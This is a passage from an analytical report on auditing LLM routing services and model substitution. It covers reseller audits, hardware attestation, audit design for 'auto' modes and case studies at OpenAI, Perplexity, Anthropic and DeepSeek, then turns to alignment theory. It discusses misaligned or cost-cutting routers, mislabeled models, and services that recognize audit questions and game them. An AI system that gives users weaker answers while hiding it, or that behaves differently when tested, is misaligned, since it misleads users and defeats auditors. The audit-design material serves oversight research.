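A service can also pass an identity test but give much worse answers than the official service. All three resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* sold an endpoint that LLMmap correctly identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On medical exam questions, the official service scored 83.8% and the resellers about 37%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the genuine model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning.

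Zhang, Zhang and Qin leave reduced reasoning out of their audit. They argue that it earns a reseller no extra profit when customers pay by the token, since a model that reasons less also produces fewer tokens to bill. The argument doesn't hold for flat subscriptions, where the operator keeps whatever it saves on reasoning. A test that confirms which model is answering a subscriber may therefore miss one of the simplest ways for the operator to cut costs.

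### Proof from the operator's side

An operator that wants to prove which model it runs can use secure hardware. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area that the operator cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware produces a certified record of the software and model weights running there, a process called attestation. Customers can compare that record with published fingerprints of the approved software and weights. They then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator's word.

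Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on one chip. With 64 requests running at once, it reduced total output by 2.9% and lengthened the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced output by 15.4%. The figure for many requests matters more to a busy service, although a large model spread over many chips might slow by a different amount. Cryptographic proofs can also show, without revealing a model's weights, that it produced a particular answer, but Cai and colleagues consider them far too slow for large models.

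*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues that detection alone cannot make a router trustworthy, because a router that passes requests between companies can also read prompts and passwords and rewrite answers. It proposes adding existing cryptographic protections in stages, each of which gives adopters some immediate benefit, and reports a working prototype with "acceptable overhead".

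In principle, an operator could use attestation for the router as well as the models. That would prove that the service ran a particular routing program with a particular cost weight. A misaligned router and a faithful cost-cutting one could both pass, because attestation would not prove that the program's predictions were accurate or show why the operator chose that weight.

### Auditing an auto mode

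All these tests and proofs check whether a service used the model it named, so they don't apply to an "auto" mode that names no model. If the subscriber with the theorem selects Auto and a weak model answers, an auditor has no named model to compare it with. If the service displays a model's name beside the answer, an auditor can check that name, but a correct name does not show that the router chose well, and no identity test can show why it chose that model.

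The usual test questions do not work well here either. A request for a random number is easy, so a sensible router will send it to the cheapest model, and an auditor cannot tell from the result where the router sends hard proofs. API-TAIL can use ordinary requests, but only for models with public weights. An audit of an auto mode therefore has to measure how well the service answers realistic requests and how the quality of its answers changes with the circumstances.

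The audit would start with a fixed set of requests that have checkable answers and range from easy to very hard. The auditor would run the set several times on every model the router might use, to learn where a stronger model helps. The auditor would then send the same requests through Auto at different times of day, in quiet and busy periods, and from accounts on different price plans. Plans can matter because a service may treat them differently. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, Fang and colleagues' test flagged the cheaper tier on five and the more expensive tier on one.

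Suppose the strong model solves 60% of the hard problems and the weak one 30%. If Auto solves 54% of them in the early morning and 42% in the afternoon, it is probably sending about 80% to the strong model in the morning and 40% in the afternoon. That estimate assumes the router is no better than chance at picking the problems that the strong model can solve. The auditor would need roughly 270 hard problems in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference at the 5% significance level. Testing three periods on each of three price plans would take about 2,400 requests. An account that sends so many may reach its usage limit and trigger a fallback, so the auditor should spread them over several accounts and record every notice about limits.

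The auditor should also send the same problems directly to the strong model at the same times. If the strong model's own score falls from 60% to 48% in the afternoon, the router may not have changed its behavior. Outsiders cannot see an operator's load, and response time is only a rough guide to it. Lin and colleagues treat response time only as supporting evidence because network conditions, queues and a change of model can all affect it.

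For some requests, the auditor should follow up on wrong answers. The auditor could send the same complaint each time, such as a request to justify the third line of a proof, and record whether the next answer is better. This would help estimate how often the router escalates after a failure.

An operator that recognizes the audit could give it special treatment. Wu and colleagues point out that a simple lookup list can defeat a fixed set of public questions, and that a secret set may leak. But if the auditor replaces the questions each month, a change in the results could come from the questions rather than the router. The auditor can instead keep a private core set for comparison over time and add new questions of similar difficulty in each round. If results on the core set improve while results on the new questions do not, the operator may have learned to recognize the core set.

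The auditor should publish results for each session as well as the average. Wu and colleagues found that some services were usually close to the reference model but occasionally very different, and that services with larger occasional differences failed more often on long tasks. An auto mode that solves 54% of the hard problems in nine sessions and 30% in the tenth still averages 51.6%, but someone who used it only during the tenth session would have had the weak model's success rate.

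## What happened in known cases of unexpected model switching

ChatGPT's auto mode has the fullest public record of any. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, changed it several times, and by September 2026 had removed it from the free plan and most paid ones. Nearly everything known about these changes comes from OpenAI. Most of what is known about the shorter episodes at Perplexity, Anthropic and DeepSeek also comes from the companies themselves.

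### The signals behind GPT-5's router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a long menu of models, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router to choose between them. According to the system card, a technical document OpenAI released with GPT-5, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' decisions to switch models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness.

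All three signals are proxies, and the first is incomplete. When a user gets a poor proof from the fast model and switches to the reasoning model, OpenAI can record that the router probably chose badly. A user who misses the error or gives up leaves no record of it. If 1,000 people get a flawed proof and only 10 switch, the switching data miss the other 990 cases. A router trained to treat not switching as a sign of satisfaction would learn to rate the fast model as good at proofs. OpenAI has not disclosed how it treated cases where users didn't switch.

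Cost is not among the three signals, but some limit on spending or delay probably entered the system elsewhere. *When LLM Routers Overpay* found that routers trained on quality alone tend to send nearly everything to the strongest model. GPT-5's fast model, however, answered most questions. The split between the two models depended on the threshold at which the router chose the reasoning model, and the system card doesn't explain how OpenAI set it. The card does disclose that a smaller "mini" version of each model took over once a user reached a usage limit.

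### Launch day

Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in math and geography, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reported, and many wanted the older models back. Altman replied on August 8 in a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in full on his blog (Willison, 2025). The day before, Altman wrote, the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He said OpenAI was also changing the decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering and to double the usage limits for Plus subscribers.

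The outage was a malfunction, if Altman's account is right. Press reports relied on his account without confirming it separately, but it is plausible. While the autoswitcher was down, some questions that should have gone to the reasoning model did not, which would have saved OpenAI money, but the company restored the more expensive behavior within about a day and publicly admitted the fault.

An outage would not have required OpenAI to move the decision boundary, so the company evidently thought the router had been making poor choices even when it was running. Its engineers may have put the boundary in the wrong place by mistake, which would make the router misaligned. Or OpenAI may have deliberately chosen a setting that saved money, then relented when users complained. Altman's post is consistent with both explanations and doesn't specify which way the boundary moved.

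A user who got a bad answer that week may have been affected by the outage, by the boundary or by a switch to a mini model at a usage limit. A question could also have gone where OpenAI intended and still got a disappointing answer, because, as Axios points out, GPT-5's fast model was much less of an advance than its reasoning model. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that the router may sometimes have sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other, but could not confirm this.

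Some users thought OpenAI was deceiving them. Deception or a fault could equally well explain the failure to reach the reasoning model, and outsiders could not inspect the router. The figures OpenAI released next were more informative.

### More people used reasoning

On August 10, Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had ever used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o, the previous default.

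These figures are evidence against the explanation that the router was built only to cut costs. Reasoning models take more computing time per answer, so a company that only wanted to save money would not want several times as many people to use them.

However, the figures count users rather than requests, so the total number of reasoning requests could have fallen even as more people used reasoning. For that to happen with the same number of users overall, the average number of requests per reasoning user would have had to drop by more than 71% on the Plus plan and more than 85% on the free plan. The average probably did fall, since many newcomers may have used reasoning only once or twice a day, but drops that large seem unlikely. OpenAI was also raising Plus subscribers' limits on reasoning at the time (LatestLY, 2025).

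It is even less clear how much of the increase came from the router. Altman's figures combine the router's choices with those of users who selected reasoning themselves, and they cover only the first few days, when many people were trying out a new product. They also leave out any savings from the fast model, which could have been cheaper to run than GPT-4o.

In the same post, Altman promised to explain how OpenAI would make "capacity tradeoffs" over the coming months, so computing power was evidently scarce. That shortage may have limited how often the router chose reasoning, even though the router, or the redesign as a whole, gave many more people access to reasoning.

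### Shorter thinking, by choice and by accident

Over the following months, OpenAI reduced how much reasoning users got by default. On September 17, 2025, according to its release notes, it let paying subscribers choose how long GPT-5 Thinking worked on a question. It also moved the default for Plus subscribers from the setting now called Extended to a shorter one, Standard, explaining that some users found the answers slow. Subscribers who preferred Extended could select it once, and ChatGPT would remember the choice.

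On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced thinking time on the two lower settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly reduced it on the Extended setting too. It made another small cut to the Standard setting on February 3 and restored Extended on February 4, 25 days after the mistake.

These changes affected how long one model thought, not which model answered. They are still a useful comparison because a policy and a malfunction arrived in the same update and looked much the same to users. Subscribers on Standard and Extended would both have noticed shorter thinking from January 10, but OpenAI had intended it only for Standard.

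The evidence for that distinction comes from OpenAI's own note, but the company's actions are consistent with it. OpenAI repaired Extended after the mistake, which a company that only wanted to save computing power would not have done. However, subscribers who had chosen Extended were the most likely to notice and complain, so the repair may partly reflect pressure from them.

### The end of automatic routing

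On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and low-cost Go plan to a reasoning model. It said this was "to maximize choice". These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu.

This explanation is weak because, by OpenAI's own wording, users kept an option they already had and lost the automatic one. Leaving Auto on the menu would have given them more choice. Other users kept Auto for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*, from March 2026, describes a redesign that still let people turn on the old Auto function under a menu called Configure.

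WIRED's reporting on the December change pointed to two other considerations, ChatGPT's daily user numbers and the cost of reasoning. Both favor the same decision, because slow answers use more computing time and may drive away people who dislike waiting. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, presents saving money as the motive, but OpenAI has not confirmed that, and it's impossible to tell from the decision alone which consideration mattered more.

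Altman's figures from August suggest how many people the change affected. When free users previously had to select reasoning themselves, under 1% did so on a given day. If the share fell from 7% back to that level, at least six in seven of the people who had been getting reasoning each day would have lost it. The actual drop may be smaller, because GPT-5's launch made the reasoning option better known.

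Some of those people would have been happy with the faster answer. Others, like the subscriber with the theorem, had questions that needed reasoning and may not have known to ask for it. In Mahmood's model, letting users choose closes the routing gap partly because they know how likely each model is to succeed. A free user who has never compared the two modes doesn't know this, and the menu doesn't help users who never open it.

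OpenAI chose and announced the removal, so it wasn't caused by a malfunction or a misaligned router. If cost was the main reason, OpenAI made the same trade as in faithful cost-cutting, but did so openly and by withdrawing the router instead of tuning it. If falling use was the main reason, the change may have matched what most free users wanted while leaving a minority worse off. The public evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

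OpenAI extended the policy to Plus and Pro subscribers on September 14, 2026, and gave no reason in the announcement. It also removed a web setting called "Higher intelligence". OpenAI said users could still give ChatGPT more time to think by selecting an option from the menu.

### How ChatGPT selects models now

As of December 2026, most ChatGPT users set the amount of thinking themselves. OpenAI introduced a slider for this on Plus and Pro in August, and it offers free users a button called Think. In GPT-5's original design, a prompt containing "think hard about this" could make the router choose the reasoning model. By October 2026, OpenAI was telling Plus and Pro subscribers that such a phrase would not change the thinking level.

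The rules differ by plan, as OpenAI's help pages explain, including OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | How a request gets more thinking | Automatic changes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user selects Think | No automatic move to reasoning for hard questions |
| Plus and Pro | The user selects a higher level | Possible switch for safety, or to another model at a usage limit |
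| Business | The user selects a higher level, or ChatGPT adds reasoning while Instant is selected | The Higher intelligence setting controls the added reasoning |
| Enterprise and Edu | The user selects a level that the workspace allows | Specialized medical routing in some workspaces; older models may switch for safety or personal finance features |

Business is therefore the main plan on which ChatGPT still automatically applies more reasoning to some ordinary questions. OpenAI warns that this added reasoning may count against the user's reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant. A Business user could use part of that allowance on questions that didn't need it and have less left for a hard one.

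On eligible paid plans, the choice is now mostly between levels of thinking, not between models. When a subscriber selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra handles Pro. In August 2025, OpenAI planned to combine GPT-5's fast and reasoning abilities in a single model "in the near future", and something close to that has happened for most paid chats.

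The operator still has an interest in saving money, which now affects usage limits and default thinking levels. Identity tests cannot check these. But a subscriber who chooses a thinking level at least knows that there was a choice. Under Auto, a weak answer might mean either that the router had classified the question as easy or that the router was down.

When OpenAI updated its "Latest" option, subscribers who had chosen it moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. OpenAI published this rule, so the change was disclosed. Its documents are inconsistent about free users, however. The October 7 release note names GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go, but the help page current in December names GPT-5.6 Luna. One of them is probably out of date, or the rollout may have been incomplete. Anyone auditing the free plan would first have to find out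 which name to test.

### Switching for safety

OpenAI ended automatic switching for hard questions on Plus and Pro in September 2026, but announced that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". These switches are meant to handle risky conversations differently, but to the user they may look the same as a routing failure, with an answer from a model or thinking level other than the one selected.

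The announcement describes a continuing policy rather than a particular incident, but OpenAI's earlier notes show how such switching worked. By October 2025, ChatGPT's router was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, the router sent these parts to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. A user who had picked a different non-reasoning model could therefore be switched in the middle of a conversation.

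The original arrangement moved people to slower models that used more computing time, so cost-cutting does not explain it. The October change sent them to the fast model instead and probably saved money. OpenAI said the fast model had caught up with the slower ones and could help people sooner. The note contains no test results, so outsiders cannot check whether the model had caught up. The speed argument is reasonable, because someone in acute distress needs a prompt reply more than someone waiting for a proof does.

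Of the four causes, a safety switch is the closest to a limit the user was told about, but the disclosure gives little detail. The 2026 announcement doesn't define "safety purposes" or name the model that takes over. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", which helps only users who already suspect a switch. By December 2026, the help page for GPT-6 no longer mentioned safety switching on Plus and Pro, although OpenAI had not announced an end to it in its release notes through October 30.

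A safety switch can also misclassify conversations, as any classifier can. If it regularly mistook a novelist's dialogue for a real crisis, it would reroute users OpenAI never intended to reroute. That would be misalignment, even though the policy behind the switch had nothing to do with money.

### A wrong label and the wrong servers

In November 2025, users of Perplexity, an AI search service that lets subscribers choose among several companies' models, found that answers labeled as a premium model's came from a cheaper one. Perplexity's chief executive called this a bug. This is more serious than an auto mode choosing a poor model, because subscribers had asked for a particular model and the service indicated they were getting it.

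"Bug" could describe two different faults here. The software may have called the cheaper model by mistake when it should have used the premium one. Or the service may have switched to the cheaper model on purpose, for example under a fallback rule for busy periods, and only the label was wrong. In that case, fixing the label would inform subscribers of the switch but leave them with the cheaper model. The chief executive's explanation supports a malfunction in what users were shown. To establish why the cheaper model answered, an investigator would need the routing logs, or at least the rule the service was meant to follow.

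Faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 also looked like model substitution from the outside. Users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic blamed bugs, one of which misrouted requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Those requests still reached Claude Sonnet 4, not a cheaper model.

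Anthropic's explanation of this episode is credible because its postmortem describes a specific bug, the change that made it worse and the measured share of requests affected. Staff or later investigators could contradict these details more easily than a general assurance. Anthropic's broader denial that it ever lowers quality to handle demand is harder to assess, because no outsider has the records needed to check it.

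The exact wording of a denial matters. Anthropic had promised never to reduce quality because of demand. In March 2026 it deliberately made its coding assistant reason less, and said it did so mainly to reduce delays. If that was the main reason, the change did not contradict the promise, though the difference may not matter much to a user whose code has become worse. In the 2025 episode, by contrast, the evidence suggests a malfunction.

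### DeepSeek's announced redirection

On September 10, 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced that developers who requested V4 Pro, its flagship model, would instead get the new V4.1 Flash from September 14 and pay the lower Flash rates. DeepSeek (2026) planned to continue this until it released V4.1 Pro. It was also retiring the older V4 Flash and temporarily redirecting requests for it so that existing software would keep working.

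DeepSeek gave both quality and cost as reasons. It wrote that tests by several parties had put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro in performance, cost, speed and total running time. TechNode (2026), which reported DeepSeek's notice to developers, describes these as internal and external tests. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Its cache, which stores earlier parts of a conversation, needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation's. DeepSeek wrote that these savings let it serve more users and that it was passing them on.

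This is quite different from the subscription in Mahmood's model, because under the billing rule a developer would have paid less for each redirected request. DeepSeek also managed scarce capacity through its prices, charging twice as much at peak hours. Developers could see those rates and move flexible work to quieter hours.

Some customers may have been worse off despite the lower price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported that V4.1 Flash's scores rivaled those of Anthropic's Opus 5 on coding but trailed them on hard reasoning. That comparison doesn't show whether V4 Pro was better at hard reasoning than its replacement. But a model can be better on average and worse on one kind of task, so a developer whose software proved theorems would have needed to test V4.1 Flash before relying on it, and DeepSeek allowed four days for this.

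The redirection may never have taken lasting effect. Yotta Labs (2026), an AI infrastructure vendor, reported that DeepSeek reversed the plan on September 14, the day it was due to start, and kept V4 Pro available at its existing prices. DeepSeek's original announcement doesn't mention a reversal. If Yotta Labs is right, a developer who read only that announcement would have wrongly believed that requests for V4 Pro were going to Flash.

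A developer could investigate by comparing the service's answers with those of V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public. Whenever the redirection was active, an identity test would probably have shown that requests for V4 Pro were getting another model's answers. A reseller secretly passing off a cheap model as an expensive one could produce the same result, but DeepSeek had published the replacement's name, the starting time and the lower price in advance.

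The announced plan therefore fits a limit the user was told about, with cost as one of the stated reasons. It would be faithful cost-cutting at the user's expense only if V4.1 Flash served some customers worse and DeepSeek accepted that to save money. DeepSeek's claim that the new model was better is evidence against this. The reported reversal shows at most that DeepSeek changed its mind. The vendor's report does not establish whether customers had objected, the replacement had disappointed or the company had some other reason.

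## What better training can correct and where it stops

Better training makes a router better at meeting its objective. Whether that helps the subscriber with the theorem depends on whose aims the objective reflects, and AI researchers disagree about whose aims a system should serve to count as aligned.

### Whose aims count

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) uses a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The operator is whoever the AI works for, which could be a company or a single user, and the definition leaves that choice open. A faithful cost-cutting router is therefore aligned if H is the company that runs the chat service, but not if H is the subscriber.

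Christiano's definition of alignment also concerns motives, not ability. If an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, Christiano counts the assistant as aligned but mistaken. By that standard, the routers that collapsed onto the smallest model were incompetent, because they had learned too little and had no rival aim. Christiano adds that the idea is hard to apply to systems with very low capabilities, which presumably include a small network that rates prompts. A definition based on choices would count these routers as misaligned, because it treats any systematic departure from the operator's intention as misalignment.

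*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals that people tend to confuse. The table applies five of them to a router, first assuming that the router serves the company and then that it serves the subscriber.

| Goal | Serving the operator | Serving the subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Apply λ exactly as set | Use the reasoning model when the prompt asks for it |
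| Expressed intentions | Send the hardest proofs to the reasoning model, even if someone mis-set λ | Aim for a correct proof, whatever the wording of the prompt |
| Revealed preferences | Repeat the trade-offs that managers accepted before | Learn from past retries and switches |
| Informed preferences | Choose as managers would if they knew which users lose out | Choose as the subscriber would if they knew each model's success rate |
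| Interests | Protect the company's long-term health | Save time and produce a proof the subscriber can rely on |

The sixth goal is values, meaning what an individual or a society judges that the system morally ought to do. Gabriel favors this goal because the others have gaps. For example, people who have had little tend to expect little, so their choices are a poor guide to what they deserve. A subscriber who has only received weak proofs may stop asking for better ones, and a router trained on that subscriber's behavior would learn that the weak model is good enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a similar objection to training on clicks, which may not reflect what benefits a person. The objection also applies to GPT-5's router, which learned partly from users' decisions to switch models.

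A user's interest doesn't settle the matter either. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it. The subscriber would benefit if the reasoning model answered every question for the same flat fee, but other subscribers might then face higher prices or longer queues. On a values-based view, a faithful cost-cutting router is misaligned only if it divides the burdens and benefits unfairly, and people disagree about what is fair. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, without first settling which moral theory is true.

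*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the broadest definition of misalignment. Under it, an AI is misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people, who include the designer, the user and anyone else affected. A faithful cost-cutting router is therefore misaligned if its objective leaves out the user's welfare. But so is nearly every router, because no objective can fully match the welfare of people whose interests conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some misalignment is inevitable, since combining many people's interests always requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue.

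### Two incomplete contracts

Their comparison with contracts is more useful for working out what training can fix. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot that earns a reward for each box and no penalty for breakages will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable in reward functions, as they are in contracts. Designers can't foresee every case, and some things they care about take too much work to specify or are too hard to measure.

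A routing service has two incomplete agreements of this kind. One is between the operator and its router, and consists of the scoring rule and the training labels. When it leaves something out, such as the difficulty of a question, the operator wants the gap filled, and engineers can try to fill it with better labels or a new objective.

The other agreement is the subscription, which may not specify which model will answer a hard question. Training cannot fill this gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that contracts between people can also have gaps because someone with private information may keep quiet about a gap when filling it would be against their interests. They doubt that this carries over neatly to machines, but it fits the subscription well. The operator knows how often it escalates failed requests, while the subscriber doesn't, and the operator may prefer not to disclose it.

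Engineers can still apply a lesson from economics to the first agreement. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, it can be better to weaken the reward for the part that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The shop can easily count repairs, but it can't easily tell whether a diagnosis was honest. Similarly, a company can measure a router's costs to a fraction of a cent, but the usefulness of its answers only roughly. If the company's tests register only half of what the strong model adds, the router will escalate too rarely, and halving λ would restore the trade-off the company wanted.

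The two agreements overlap more than this suggests, because the targets an operator gives its staff are proxies too. Daily user numbers, reportedly one of the reasons OpenAI ended automatic reasoning for free users, stand in for something like lasting loyalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Facebook's acknowledgment that pursuing clicks may damage people's long-term engagement with the network, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks can meet its target and still harm the company. Similarly, a router that raises daily use but drives away people with hard questions may be misaligned with its operator, even if the staff who set the target see it as faithful cost-cutting.

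This reply works only when poor service eventually reduces the operator's profit. In Mahmood's two-model example, the user with the valuable proof never gives up, so even an operator that could perfectly measure its own long-term profit would choose the weak model.

### Putting a weight on the user

Suppose the operator decides to count the user's gain for its own sake. It could choose the model with the highest value of

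wU − C

where U is the user's gain, C is the operator's expected cost, and w is the weight it gives the user. In the two-model example, the strong model gives the user 0.111 more and costs the operator 0.167 more. The choice changes only if 0.111w exceeds 0.167, which means that w must be above 1.5.

An operator with w = 1 values a dollar of benefit to the user as much as a dollar of its own costs, and it still picks the weak model. To pick the strong one, it must be willing to spend $1.50 to give the user $1 of benefit.

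The threshold is much lower in some other cases. The table compares the main example with a group of users whose requests the weak model handles less well, and with tasks on which a model that fails once will fail on every retry. In the last two rows, the user stops after one attempt and an abandoned task costs the operator 0.1.

| Case | Operator's extra cost for the strong model | User's extra gain | Weight at which the choice changes |
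|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.167 | 0.111 | 1.5 |
| Weak model succeeds 20% of the time instead of 30% | 0.083 | 0.278 | 0.3 |
| Retries never help, task worth 1 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Retries never help, task worth 10 | 0.19 | 5.9 | 0.03 |

An operator with w = 1 would use the strong model in every case but the first. The usual complaint about faithful cost-cutting, that the operator saves a little while the user loses a lot, therefore applies only to the last three rows. Deliberate slowing is even harder to justify, because in the earlier example it saves the operator 0.047 per task and costs the user at least 0.467, so any weight above 0.1 rules it out.

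The new rule is the scoring rule in another form. Dividing wU − C by w gives U − C/w, which is quality minus λ times cost, where quality is the user's gain and λ is 1/w. An operator that sets λ has therefore already put a weight on its users, knowingly or not. In practice the two rules match only roughly, because most routers measure quality by accuracy on a single attempt and ignore the user's time and the value of the task.

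Engineers can train a router to apply any value of w. They could label past requests with the model that has the highest wU − C, then train the router on those labels. For requests like the main example, the label would be "weak" at w = 1.4 and "strong" at w = 1.6. Routers trained at the two weights could learn from the same records and predict their labels equally well, and nothing in the records would show which weight was right. The engineers could instead estimate w from managers' past decisions, but that would recover only the weight the managers had been using. Gabriel makes the general point that studying what people do cannot by itself establish what they ought to do.

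Better predictions can even hurt users if the weight is too low. Mahmood urges developers to build routers that estimate each task's value to the user and each model's chance of success. Suppose half of all tasks are worth 1 to the user, half are worth 0.25, and an abandoned task costs the operator 0.5. An operator that cannot tell the tasks apart does best by escalating about 47% of all failures, the lowest rate at which users with the less valuable tasks will stay. That rate also benefits users with the more valuable tasks, who gain 0.725.

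Now suppose the router becomes accurate enough to tell the two kinds of task apart. The operator stops escalating the valuable tasks, because the users who bring them will stay anyway. These users, who care most about their tasks, get worse service. Their gain falls to 0.667, and the operator saves 0.0875 on each of their tasks. The other users are no better off.

### Design measures the operator may not want

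Engineers can also build protections for users directly into a service. An operator that gives no weight to users' interests will adopt a protection only if it is cheap or brings in business, so the test of each one is whether it works without the operator's goodwill.

A minimum quality level excludes any model whose predicted quality for a request falls below a floor. In the main example, a floor of 0.5 on the chance of success would rule out the weak model and cost the operator another 0.167 per task, while a floor of 0.25 would change nothing. An operator that doesn't want to pay the extra 0.167 can set the floor at 0.25 and still advertise a guarantee. A high floor can also hurt users with minor tasks, who may prefer the quick, weak model.

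Showing the model's name takes almost no engineering work. The technology newsletter Platformer argues in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that AI companies should give users control, or transparency where control isn't possible, because platforms will push people to the cheapest option whenever they can. It adds that someone who sees the ordinary GPT-5 model answer a complicated question well may stop asking for the reasoning model. An operator may welcome a visible name when its cheap model does well. When the cheap model does badly, showing its name invites complaints, so the operator has the least reason to show it where users most need it.

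Telling users a model's name also helps more if they can try the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced in March that GPT-5.4 mini would take over when paying subscribers reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that it would not appear in the menu of models. A subscriber who saw the name could not have selected the model beforehand to test it on proofs.

In the main example, manual override, which lets the user choose the model, costs the operator 0.167 each time the user picks the strong one. So an operator charging a flat subscription needs some reason to offer it, such as competition. What the user gets by overriding can also change. OpenAI periodically adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models, and warns that thinking time is not directly comparable between models. A subscriber can always select Extended, but OpenAI decides how much thinking that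 setting provides.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an override that suits both users and OpenAI. Since November 2025, it has offered users a smaller model once they have used 90% of their five-hour allowance. Switching gives them up to four times as much use from the remaining tenth. Users decide whether the weaker model is good enough for the rest of their work, and OpenAI can save computing power without switching anyone against their wishes.

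Operators can also let customers control the cost setting, as Microsoft does with the Quality, Balanced and Cost modes of its Azure model router. Operators have good reason to offer this when customers pay for each request, because a customer who chooses Quality also pays for it. On a flat subscription, everyone could choose the highest-quality setting at no extra charge, and the operator would probably respond with usage limits.

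The economics of incomplete contracts offers a further argument for customer control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that when a contract cannot cover everything, the most valuable arrangement gives control to the party whose decisions affect the joint result most. In routing, only the user knows what the proof is worth, and only the operator knows what each model costs to run. If each request has a price, the user can learn about the cost from it. A user in the main example who paid exactly what each attempt cost the operator would choose the weak model. If retries never helped, the weak model would leave a net gain of 0.15 and the strong one 0.4, so the user would choose the strong one. An operator with w = 1 would make the same choice in both cases, but with pricing nobody at the company has to choose a weight.

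This works less well when the operator charges customers its costs plus a percentage, because it then has a reason to promote expensive models. It also protects only the customer who controls the setting, who may be an employer rather than the employee asking the hard question.

### Rules for the model and rules for the router

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave and train their models to follow it. These documents limit what a business can make a model do to users, so one might expect them to limit routing as well.

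Anthropic and OpenAI describe the parties differently. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance when it helps people: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API (the interface through which businesses use its models), and the end users. An operator might be a firm that runs its help desk on Claude. When Anthropic runs a chat service itself, it is the operator for the purposes of routing, but not in the constitution's sense. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, from a developer who builds on its models, or from a user, and has no role called operator.

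OpenAI lets developers restrict what users get. A developer can make the model a math tutor that gives hints but withholds the solution, or a shop assistant that steers customers toward the shop's own products. Developers cannot override OpenAI's highest-level rules, which it calls root-level rules. One of these bars the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

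Anthropic's constitution also protects users with a rule, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A business therefore cannot rely on Claude to pose as a human employee, but the rule does not entitle users to know which AI model they are talking to.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not write their guidelines for model behavior with routers in mind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's mainline, general-access Claude models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A small classifier that sorts requests falls outside both documents. The Spec bars OpenAI's chat model from pushing free users toward a paid plan, but that rule doesn't cover a router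 that gives them answers weak enough to make upgrading attractive. This gap in the rules is not evidence that OpenAI routes people this way.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since the October 2025 edition that contains these rules, most recently in August 2026. Its summaries of the revisions don't mention choosing between models.

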